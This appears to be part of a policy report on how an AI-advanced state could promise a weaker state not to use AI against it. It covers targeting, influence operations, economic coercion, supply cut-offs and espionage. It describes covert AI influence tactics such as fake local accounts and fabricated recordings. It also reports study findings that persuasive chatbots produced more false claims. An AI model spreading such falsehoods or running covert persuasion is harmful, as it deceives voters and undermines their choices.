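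*The Washington Post* reported that in the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran, the Maven Smart System, a military data platform running Anthropic's Claude, proposed hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. Cooper was describing the analysis, so his remark doesn't show how long it took to approve targets.

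Central Command reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long each approval took either, because many officers can work at once and planners had probably chosen many of the fixed sites long before.

The time matters because the law requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and identifying the particular person or object. Someone who selects the target can complete all four steps before launching a weapon, but an officer with 20 seconds has to rely on the software for most of them.

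### What the United States and China have said about human control

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in two different ways in an interview with CNBC on 20 November 2026. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI being the administration's term for AI. That would cover even a small strike. But Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. That wording would not cover minor operations, which surely include a single drone looking for a launcher.

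"Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who switches on a weapon in the morning has been involved in whatever it hits that afternoon. Even so, the first version might require the United States to change its policy. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no American rule requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in each decision to fire, although officials often cite one.

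The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is narrower and clearer. It rules out a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself, but it doesn't mention AI used to watch for an incoming attack, pick targets for a war plan or advise a president to fire.

Both statements govern how AI is used, regardless of the target. Suppose a model analyses the recipient's air defences, selects 300 targets, assigns a missile to each and drafts the order, and a general reads the plan and signs it. The attack complies with either version of the Shenzhen understanding, and the 2024 statement doesn't apply because the missiles are conventional. Like every country, the recipient benefits if human control makes an accidental war less likely, but neither statement protects it from a deliberate attack.

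### How the promise turns into a promise not to attack

If neither human control nor a ban on autonomous weapons is enough, the recipient could ask the assurer to renounce all AI-assisted force. The argument that this can't work has six steps:

1. An assurance about armed force covers either autonomous weapons alone or every attack that AI assists.
2. If it covers autonomous weapons alone, the assurer may still use AI to find the recipient's forces, choose targets and plan the attack, as long as people approve the strikes.
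3. Most military AI works this way, so the narrow promise barely protects the recipient.
4. If the assurance covers every attack that AI assists, then one use of AI anywhere in the preparation breaks it.
5. Modern armed forces use AI throughout their work, so they can't attack without it.
6. The wide promise is therefore a promise not to attack at all.

States already promise in the UN Charter not to use force against each other, so an assurance that keeps the Charter's exceptions gives the recipient almost nothing new. Without those exceptions, the state giving the assurance would lose its right to defend itself.

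The claim that a ban on autonomous weapons barely protects the recipient is mostly right, because human approval need not slow an attack much. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, and twenty officers could approve 28,800. If each target took an hour, the twenty officers would approve 160. A ban on autonomous weapons does not set how long officers must spend on each target.

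But "barely" is a little too strong. As long as a person has to pick each target, a drone hunting for mobile launchers needs a working link until the operator has marked one. The recipient can jam that link, and jammers are cheap compared with missiles. This defence fails against drones that search by themselves.

Armed forces can still attack without AI. A ship can fire a cruise missile at a building whose coordinates an analyst measured by hand. A campaign against hundreds of moving targets is harder to carry out without AI, and armed forces depend on AI more every year. Whether they can attack without it also depends on how the drafters define use. If the definition covers any AI that runs during the preparation of an attack, an AI weather forecast for the pilots would count as use.

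The first step is the weakest, because drafters could choose something in between. They might forbid the assurer to attack any target that AI had proposed, while allowing AI in maintenance, supply and weather forecasting. This ban would have covered Maven's reported role in the Iran war, and an army could comply without giving up all its software. But it would be hard to say when software starts proposing targets. A program that outlines every vehicle in a satellite photograph has arguably proposed all of them. The recipient would also need evidence from inside the assurer's headquarters, which it is very unlikely to get during a war. So the argument doesn't prove that every clause must fail, but intermediate ones are difficult to enforce.

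### Three possible ways out

One response is to write a non-aggression pledge that doesn't mention AI. This solves the problem of proof, because a missile strike is plain to see and nobody has to discover which software planned it. But such pledges mostly repeat the UN Charter and have a poor record. The Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939 despite a non-aggression pact signed in 1932, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 despite one signed in 1939.

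A non-aggression pledge would be worth more if breaking it had a consequence that the Charter doesn't impose. The obvious consequence is that the recipient may resume developing frontier AI, but after years without development, this would help very little in a war that might last weeks. The recipient should ask for something faster, such as a third country's commitment to supply air defences and its own best AI within days of an attack.

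The assurer could instead promise not to carry out attacks that AI made possible. This applies the but-for test to a whole attack, and it has some appeal because it targets what AI adds to the assurer's power. But it requires evidence from secret war plans, and it protects the weakest recipients least. In 1991 the United States and its allies defeated Iraq's army in about six weeks without any advanced AI. A great power could nearly always have attacked a small country without AI, so it could nearly always claim that AI had not made the attack possible.

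The test is more useful to a recipient that is hard to attack by ordinary means. If a country relies on mobile, concealed missile launchers, an attack that destroyed all of them within an hour might be impossible without AI. But in that case, a promise not to attack the launchers would be simpler, because neither side would have to argue about what the assurer could have done without AI.

Exempting self-defence would remove the assurer's main objection to a wide promise, but with a general exemption the promise would forbid AI in hardly any attack that the UN Charter doesn't already make illegal. The assurer would also be the first to judge whether the exemption applied, and it could claim self-defence for an invasion, as President Putin did when he invoked the Charter's article on self-defence on the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

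A narrower exemption works better. The 2012 US directive let supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. An assurance could likewise let the assurer keep Phalanx and similar defences, while promising never to use on the recipient's territory any weapon that can choose its own targets, even in a lawful war.

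Unlike a ban on all AI-assisted force, a ban on autonomous weapons would leave the assurer able to fight back, because its officers could still select targets with AI's help. Like China's nuclear pledge, it would also go beyond what the UN Charter already requires. The ICRC has proposed that a future treaty prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and an assurer that refused the full ban might accept this narrower one.

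The ban would still burden the assurer. Under the capability test, it would need drones without search software for any war with the recipient, and its generals would object to losing aircraft to jamming that better software could defeat. The recipient would remain exposed to a missile campaign planned by AI and approved by officers. Only the plain promise not to attack covers such a campaign, so a recipient should ask for that promise as well as the ban.

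## Influence operations and economic coercion

A government can try to get what it wants from another country by winning over that country's voters or restricting its trade until its leaders give way. Neither counts as force under the UN Charter, but both come under the rule of non-intervention, which protects a state's freedom to make its own political choices.

### What non-intervention protects

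The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, defined unlawful intervention in its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States. An intervention is unlawful if it uses "methods of coercion" to influence a decision that each state may make freely, such as the choice of its political system or foreign policy. US support for the contra rebels met both conditions because it was meant to force Nicaragua's government to change its policies. The Court didn't think it mattered whether the United States also wanted to overthrow that government.

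Persuasion usually involves no coercion. Voters who change their minds after hearing a foreign government's argument have still made their own choice, even if the argument was bad. A few governments think disinformation can amount to coercion. New Zealand wrote in 2020 that a long, coordinated campaign might break the rule against intervention if it significantly undermined another country's response to a pandemic. Germany's 2021 example was disinformation that deliberately stirs up riots and so obstructs an election. In both examples the harm goes well beyond a change of opinion.

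The Court spent much less time on economic pressure. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and, in May 1985, banned trade with it. Nicaragua argued that these measures together were a systematic violation of the principle of non-intervention. The Court replied in one sentence that it could not regard them as a breach. It gave no reasons, so the judgment doesn't show how much more pressure would have been unlawful. But if a full trade embargo did not breach the general rule, a state facing milder economic pressure can't expect that rule to protect it.

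A promise "not to intervene" would therefore leave the assurer free to carry out most of the influence operations and economic coercion that a recipient fears. The recipient would need the assurer to renounce specific acts.

### Four kinds of influence

Suppose the recipient is about to hold a referendum on leasing a port to the assurer's navy. The assurer could use AI to affect the result in several ways:

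- Open advocacy. The assurer's embassy runs a chatbot under its own name that argues for the lease.
- Hidden sponsorship. AI agents working for the assurer's intelligence service run thousands of accounts that seem to belong to local people.
- Falsehood. The agents circulate an invented recording of the lease's main opponent taking a bribe.
- Interference with voting. The agents send people in hostile districts the wrong polling date, or break into the electoral roll and delete names.

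Embassies have always argued for their governments' policies, and a promise that stopped them would forbid ordinary diplomacy. At the other extreme, interfering with voting overrides people's choice, whatever they believe. New Zealand's 2020 statement gives manipulating a vote count as an example of what the principle of non-intervention may forbid.

Hidden sponsorship and falsehood are harder to classify, and they often occur together. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. This repetition makes a promise about AI harder to draft.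 If someone had faked the video by hand, the sponsor would have used no AI, but American chatbots would still have passed the false claims on to voters.

Countries like Russia are not the only ones that run influence operations. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to discourage Filipinos from taking a Chinese vaccine.

Outsiders may also be unable to see AI's part in such a campaign. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that the three countries have used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, though it was unclear in mid-October whether they were using the same tactics on the US midterm elections. AI might identify the audience and the best week to reach it, while people write every post.

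### What the persuasion experiments found

A recipient's interest in an influence clause depends partly on how persuasive AI is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this, describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end. In between, most chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers compared these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

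The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. They moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

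*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In one, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. The shift was larger, at more than 10 points, in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on it.

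Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the two measures are different, because a voter can feel three points warmer towards a candidate and still vote for the other one.

AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes, but AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. AI remained more persuasive even after the debaters spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

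AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters.

### What they leave unknown about real campaigns

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Foreign agents would hide this, which could make them more effective, or less effective if people found out. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that Lin and colleagues did not measure how participants voted.

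Some evidence suggests that AI affects behaviour differently from opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatting with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. But the models and methods that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. AI mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause, while it mainly increased signing among people who did. A foreign campaign might therefore be better at getting existing supporters to act than at converting opponents. But signing a petition is easy, and nobody knows whether the effect extends to joining a strike or a riot.

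The biggest unknown is whether people would talk to a political chatbot for nine minutes if nobody paid them. Suppose the assurer's agents hold such a conversation with one in every hundred of the recipient's voters. If each conversation has the average effect, and 40% of that effect lasts until polling day a month later, opinion across the electorate moves by about 0.04 points out of 100, which could decide only an extremely close vote. Short messages reach people more easily, and chatbots may not be more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a test with 5,267 people in which a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds.

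So the experiments don't show that a foreign state could swing an election with AI, but they are relevant to drafting an influence clause. One finding is that this level of persuasion doesn't require a frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An influence clause that covered only "advanced AI" would miss a system like this.

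The study also found that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual claims, and that the most persuasive settings produced more false claims. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A state that promised not to spread falsehoods could probably keep most of AI's persuasive power by having its agents make true claims that all favour one side.

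### China's wording and the free-speech objection

Some governments would prefer a much wider promise. In October 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion", spreading disinformation and "intervening in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order". China has therefore publicly endorsed the idea of an influence clause, although the initiative is not binding and does not define these terms. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) omits this passage and focuses on giving countries access to AI.

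The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc that includes China and Russia, used similar language in its 2009 agreement on information security. The agreement lists as a threat the spread of information that harms other states' political and economic systems or their spiritual, moral and cultural life. In 2011 China, Russia and two other members proposed a code of conduct at the UN under which states would cooperate to curb information that undermined other countries' stability. Six members submitted a revised version in 2015, under which states would not use information technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs or to undermine their stability. The UN has adopted neither version.

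The United States, its allies and free-speech groups object that such wording would also cover journalism. Reporters in dozens of countries used search software to go through 11.5 million leaked documents from a Panamanian law firm, and Iceland's prime minister resigned within days of the first stories in 2016. Reporters with a similar leak today would use AI. A government that lost its leader this way could accurately say that AI had undermined its political stability. The wording would apply even if the story were true, because it concerns the harm that information does.

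An assurance that binds only governments wouldn't restrict independent newspapers, but it could still affect journalism that governments fund. Many states fund broadcasters that report on other countries, and a recipient could call an unwelcome documentary manipulation by the state that paid for it. The risk to the press is greater if the assurer also promises to restrain its companies and residents. That duty makes sense for hacking, which most countries already treat as a crime, but for speech it would require the assurer to censor its own press. The United States almost certainly couldn't accept it. When it joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it refused on free-speech grounds to be bound by the treaty's ban on propaganda for war.

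China's initiative asks companies that sell AI abroad to "strictly abide by" the laws of the countries they supply. Where the law forbids criticism of the country's leaders, a supplier would have to train its chatbot not to criticize them. A company may accept that as a condition of doing business there, but a promise about hostile acts should not require it, because answering a question honestly is not a hostile act.

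### A promise not to hide

A better clause would depend on who is behind the message rather than on its content. The assurer's government could promise not to use AI to pose as the recipient's citizens, or to take part in the recipient's political debates without disclosing its involvement. This would allow the embassy's chatbot and a broadcaster that operates under its own name. Running the thousands of fake local accounts would break the promise even if everything they posted were true, so nobody would have to rule on what was true or who had been manipulated.

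A reasonable objection to this is that governments sometimes give hidden help to people who would go to prison if it became known, such as exiled journalists' sources at home and the journalists themselves. The drafters could allow for this by covering only AI-operated accounts and personas, not funding. A recipient state that jails journalists would dislike the exception, but a democratic assurer would probably insist on it.

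Limiting the clause to AI makes more sense here than it did for attacks on power grids. If a political chat takes 14 minutes, as it typically did in the contest with the debaters, a hundred staff working eight-hour days can hold about 3,400 a day. An AI system can hold that many at once. The clause would take away that scale but leave the assurer the old methods of covert influence, which states have long lived with. It would be hard to enforce, because the recipient might identify a network of fake accounts but be unable to prove which government ran it.

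A promise not to interfere with voting need not mention AI. The assurer can commit not to use any means to alter voter rolls or vote counts, or to mislead people about when, where or how to vote. Few governments would want to defend such conduct openly, and the facts are usually easy to check, such as whether a stated polling date is correct.

An assurer could reach almost everyone in a country that has no frontier AI of its own. Such a country will probably use the assurer's AI, so its citizens may ask the assurer's chatbots about politics every day. The assurer's government could quietly tell a company to train its model to favour the port lease. Outside experiments, the main limit on persuasion is getting people to engage, and this limit wouldn't apply because people would use the chatbot by choice.

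The recipient should therefore ask the assurer not to order or press its companies to favour any side in the recipient's politics. Unusually, the recipient could test for a breach from outside by putting the same ten thousand questions to the model every month and looking for changes in the answers. But bias in a model doesn't prove that anyone ordered it. In the election experiments that Vargiu and Nai describe, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to facts.

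### How the European Union defines economic coercion

The law on economic pressure has a clearer text to borrow from. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets the EU retaliate when another country uses trade to force its hand. Under Article 2, economic coercion has these elements:

- A foreign state applies or threatens a measure "affecting trade or investment".
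- It does so to make the EU or a member state adopt, change, stop or refrain from "a particular act". Even stating a position on an issue counts as an act.
- In doing so, it interferes in "legitimate sovereign choices".

An omission can count as a "measure" if international law attributes it to the state. This matters because states can often deny applying economic pressure. In late 2021, after Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius under its own name, Lithuanian exporters could no longer clear goods through Chinese customs. China denied that it was blocking trade.

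EU officials must also weigh how severe the measure is, whether the state has a pattern of such behaviour, whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter, and whether it has a legitimate concern that other countries recognise, such as human rights or international peace. These factors leave a lot of room for judgement, which the EU can accept because its own institutions make the decision. But in an assurance between two states, each side would apply the factors in its own favour.

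The European Union states in the regulation's preamble that serious economic coercion breaks customary international law. It relies on a 1970 UN declaration that no state may use economic measures to make another subordinate "the exercise of its sovereign rights". Ukraine's Budapest Memorandum uses a very similar phrase. The International Court cited the declaration in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment but still found that the American embargo did not breach customary law. The EU's view may have become more widely accepted since then, but a recipient would be unwise to rely on it.

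### Planned sanctions and lost markets

Suppose the recipient's parliament is about to vote to recognise a government that the assurer opposes. An AI system at the assurer's trade ministry searches customs records and finds that the recipient's clinics buy nearly all their dialysis filters from two of the assurer's companies. The ministry threatens to block the exports unless parliament cancels the vote.

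This is economic coercion under the EU's definition because the ministry has threatened a trade measure to prevent a particular act. It would be coercion without AI too. An economist with a spreadsheet could have found the same weakness in a few weeks, and the patients would be in the same danger. As with attacks on power grids, the clause would work better without the word "AI". It could prohibit coercive trade measures however officials planned them, perhaps only for goods such as medicine and food, so that a power that relies on sanctions might consider it.

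The assurer would need one exception allowing it to impose sanctions if the recipient secretly started training a frontier model, since sanctions would be among the few nonviolent ways to respond. The EU's allowance for legitimate concerns would probably cover this, but it is too vague to settle a dispute. The two parties could agree that the assurer may impose sanctions once an outside body has confirmed a breach.

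Losing markets to AI-driven competitors could damage the recipient more than any sanctions. If companies in the assurer's country use AI to design better and cheaper goods for ten years, whole industries in the recipient's country may close. But this isn't coercion, because nobody has demanded anything and selling a good product is not a measure by a state. It would become coercion if the assurer's government paid its companies to undercut the recipient's steelworks and offered to stop in return for the port.

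The recipient still has a fair complaint, because it gave up technology that might have let its own companies compete. The remedy, which lies outside the pledge, is a larger share of the benefits or the freedom to put tariffs on the goods in question.

### Whether cutting off AI counts as using it

The assurer could also cut off the recipient's access to AI. This is a serious threat to a recipient that has built no frontier models, because its hospitals, banks and tax office may come to depend on somebody else's. Suppliers can withdraw digital services quickly. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended services to the company. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court.

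Whether a cut-off is coercion under the EU's definition depends on its purpose. If the assurer threatens to disconnect the recipient's hospitals unless it changes its vote at the UN, that is plainly coercion, even though switching off is an omission. If the assurer needs the chips at home during a shortage, the cut-off isn't coercion. A cut-off meant simply to keep another country weak probably isn't either, because the state imposing it isn't seeking any particular act. American restrictions on chip sales to China, which aim mainly to preserve a technological lead, arguably fall outside the definition for this reason. The definition also doesn't cover a company that withdraws by its own decision, as OpenAI did in July 2024 when it blocked access to its programming interface from China.

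There is a good argument for having the pledge cover cutting off AI access anyway. The recipient depends on foreign AI because it kept its side of the bargain, so the assurer would be exploiting a weakness that the bargain created. A cut-off could also have the same effects as a cyberattack. For example, if a foreign model balances the load on the recipient's power grid, disconnecting it might black out a city.

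Still, withholding AI is hardly using it. A state can keep a non-use promise indefinitely, without spending anything, by leaving the other side alone. Supplying AI takes chips, electricity and staff every day, and the parties have to agree on quality and price. If the pledge required supply, a late delivery would count as the same kind of breach as an attack, and the recipient might claim the right to start building frontier AI over a billing dispute. The assurer also needs to be able to switch models off for good reasons, such as a model breaking into other people's systems, without first checking whether a treaty allows it.

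A non-use assurance should forbid the assurer from disabling what the recipient already has, but not from refusing to supply something. Suppose the recipient runs a purchased model in its own data centre, and the assurer sends a signal that locks the chips. The assurer has then acted on equipment in another country without the owner's consent, much as a hacker would. If the model runs in the assurer's data centres and the assurer closes the account, it has stopped providing a service, and a recipient that wants protection against that needs a different kind of promise.

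### A separate supply guarantee

A supply guarantee is a promise to help, and could go in a separate agreement alongside the assurance. The Nicaragua case shows why the recipient should get it in writing. According to the International Court of Justice, a state may stop trading with another whenever it sees fit, unless a treaty or some other legal obligation requires it to continue. Nicaragua had such a treaty with the United States, a 1956 agreement on friendship and commerce that either side could end with a year's written notice. The United States gave notice the same day it announced the embargo. The Court held that the embargo broke the treaty, even though it did not breach the general rule of non-intervention.

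The American defence failed partly because the treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, and the Court decided for itself that the embargo was not necessary. Some trade agreements instead allow measures that a party "considers necessary", which leaves far more to that party's own judgement. An assurer will want a security exception in a supply guarantee, and the recipient should insist that it say "necessary" rather than "considers necessary".

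The guarantee also has to specify what the assurer must supply, which might be a fixed amount of computing capacity for civilian use and models no more than a year behind the assurer's best. China might find this easy to endorse in principle, since its 2023 initiative opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures" and calls for countries to share AI under open-source terms.

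But winning in court did not reopen Nicaragua's trade. The United States had withdrawn from the case before the judgment, and it kept the embargo until 1990. Help from elsewhere could also be slow. Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, EU officials normally have up to four months to examine a complaint, and member governments then have up to ten weeks to decide whether the conduct amounts to coercion. Together these steps can take about six months, which is too long for a hospital that has lost the software it uses to read scans.

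The recipient would be safer with a backup already in place. The assurer could leave a working copy of a recent model with a neutral country, which would hand it over if supply stopped, and the recipient could keep enough chips of its own to run it. The assurer may worry that the recipient would build a frontier programme from the copy, so it would probably ask to inspect those chips. The recipient could also keep an open model such as GLM 5.2 as a weaker fallback, since nobody can withdraw a file it has already downloaded.

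Notice still helps, but the parties should base its length on how long the recipient would need to replace what it loses. If the recipient would need three years to build an adequate model of its own, a year's notice would leave it relying on an aging stored copy for two years.

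## Intelligence collection and strategic planning

Intelligence collection and strategic planning are the hardest of the six candidate acts to put in an assurance because they are hard to detect, harm no one until a government acts on the results, and are routine for every large state. If the assurer blocks a shipment of dialysis filters, the recipient's hospitals notice within days, but the recipient may never know that the assurer's analysts have read its diplomatic cables or that the assurer's planners have worked out how the recipient would respond to a blockade.

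### Whether peacetime spying is lawful

States have agreed some rules about spies in wartime, but no treaty deals directly with spying in peacetime. Terry (2020), in *The Riddle of the Sands*, defines peacetime espionage as a state's gathering of information that is not public and that another state wants to keep secret. A ministry that uses AI to translate a neighbour's newspapers is therefore not spying, however many it reads. Terry finds that lawyers hold three views of espionage proper:

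- It is lawful. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice held that states may do whatever no rule forbids, and no rule forbids spying. Supporters add that every state spies, and that a government which can see a crisis coming may not need to use force.
- It is unlawful, because a spy exercises one state's power inside another. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, told senators in 1960 that all espionage violates sovereignty, soon after the Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane.
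- It is neither. International law does not endorse spying or prohibit it.

Terry thinks most peacetime spying is unlawful but wants lawyers to judge each operation separately. This is sensible because photographing a port from orbit and burgling an embassy are both espionage, but only the burglary breaks an obvious rule. The International Court of Justice has not helped clarify the law. When Iran accused American diplomats of spying in the 1980 case over the Tehran hostages, the Court said that Iran had not substantiated the charge and that even proven spying would not have justified taking hostages.

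In *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, Terry (2024) argues that a state that copies files from a foreign server is exercising power on another state's territory, even if the server keeps working. He relies on the same *Lotus* judgment as his opponents, because it also held that a state may not exercise such power without permission. He compares the copying to the Chinese balloon of 2023, which American officials called a clear violation of sovereignty without alleging any damage.

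Governments also disagree about whether cyber espionage is permissible. In February 2024 the African Union declared for its 55 members that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computers on another's territory without authorisation. Canada, New Zealand and the United States have argued that international law does not regulate pure spying, according to Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*. Austria says that cyber espionage may violate sovereignty, even when the target is a company. China has said that no state should spy through computer networks, although Anthropic traced the 2025 hacking campaign to what it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group.

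CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* explains that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual think calling an operation espionage does not make it lawful, and that the method used affects whether it is lawful. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden* points out that a state which won't admit to an operation has not claimed any right to carry it out, which weakens the argument that states have made spying lawful by doing it for so long.

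Because the law is so unsettled, a recipient would need an explicit promise. But the bargain itself depends on spying, because the assurer needs to know whether the recipient is secretly training a frontier model and will not take its word. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same need in 1972, when they limited missile defences and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other "national technical means" of checking compliance. An assurer that gave up AI-assisted intelligence altogether would be worse at detecting cheating and might abandon the deal over a rumour.

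### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

The best-known agreement to limit spying distinguishes acceptable purposes from unacceptable ones. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The agreement covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests about malicious cyber activity, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

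The pledge did not cover hacking for national security. The omission was deliberate, or at least convenient, because America's spies wanted to be free to do such hacking themselves. Earlier in 2015 the US government had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the personnel files of millions of its employees. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of salutes them", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

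The pledge therefore restricts the purpose of spying but not the method. An intelligence officer who broke into an aircraft maker's network would violate it if the officer wanted the designs for a company that builds airliners, but not if the designs were for the air force. CCDCOE notes that general international law does not distinguish commercial spying from other kinds, so the two governments had agreed to something new. Two months later the G20, a group of the largest economies, adopted almost the same words.

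At first China seemed to comply. The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups it traced to China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had indicted Chinese officers for economic espionage in 2014, and by August 2015 it was reportedly preparing sanctions, so China may have been responding to pressure. When the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers in December 2018, its deputy head said that China had broken the pledge.

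Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, offers several explanations for why China's compliance with the pledge did not last. China may never have meant to comply for long, and may have signed because the pledge suited a campaign against corruption in its army and a move to quieter hacking. Xi may have regarded the pledge as a personal understanding with Obama that lapsed when Donald Trump took office. Or the wording may have been too vague, because neither leader said where commercial advantage ended and national security began. Many new technologies serve both, so Chinese officials could sincerely regard stealing them as a security matter. The Trump administration then began to describe economic security as national security, which made that reading easier to defend.

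The first explanation best fits the fall in hacking before the pledge, but drafters can address only the third. A purpose test would be even weaker for AI than it was in 2015, because chip designs, training methods and models all have military uses, so a spy could nearly always give a security reason for taking them. An outsider also can't tell whether the 2025 campaign against technology companies and chemical manufacturers broke the Obama-Xi pledge, because the answer depends on who was meant to benefit from the files.

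It would be better for the assurer to promise that its government will never pass stolen business information to a company, whatever the reason for stealing it. A breach would leave some evidence outside the intelligence service, such as a rival's product with the same odd flaw as the original. The promise is hard to apply to a defence contractor that also sells to civilians. The air force will want to show the contractor stolen designs, and the contractor's engineers will still remember them when they go back to working on airliners.

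### When an agency can read everything

American intelligence agencies already use AI to process the information they collect. The CIA uses it to sort, translate and transcribe material, according to the Aspen Institute (2024), and Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across 18 agencies were using a CIA tool that summarises public sources. William Burns, then the CIA's director, said that new tools also helped with secretly acquired information, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025).

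The number of human analysts used to limit how much intercepted communication a state could read. If a recipient state had 20 million adults who each wrote or spoke 5,000 words a day over phones and the internet, they would produce 100 billion words a day. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take more than 830,000 analysts. A language model would have to process about 133 billion tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge for text. At ten cents per million tokens, the price of some small models in 2025, this would cost about $13,000 a day. Intercepting and transcribing the calls would cost extra, but a rich state could easily afford it.

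AI could remove a practical limit on bulk interception, which is that people cannot listen to every call they record. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an American programme that recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for up to a month. An agency had to choose whose calls to listen to, and almost everyone else was safe because they were of no interest to it. Even if states put up with that, they might not put up with the use of AI, although the interception is the same.

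AI removes that protection, and this seems to change the act of spying. An assurer that reads everything can learn which members of parliament are in debt, which officers resent their commanders and which journalists have something to hide. The usual defence of spying also gets weaker, because an agency that wants to find out whether a neighbour is preparing to attack needs to read its generals' messages but learns little more from those of ordinary civilians.

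The assurer could promise to use AI to analyze only the communications of the recipient's government, armed forces and AI developers. It would still get the intelligence it needs to check that the recipient is keeping the agreement, and ordinary citizens would regain some of the protection they had when they were not worth an analyst's time. But the recipient could not check compliance and would probably learn of a breach only if a whistleblower like Edward Snowden revealed it, so in practice citizens' best protection is encryption.

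### Knowing how to break a code

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government, and they consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Anthropic was much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

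If the United States had promised a recipient not to use AI to read its encrypted messages, neither the December discovery nor the report to the government would have broken the promise, because having a capability is different from using it. Nuclear assurances rest on the same distinction, since the states that give them keep their warheads.

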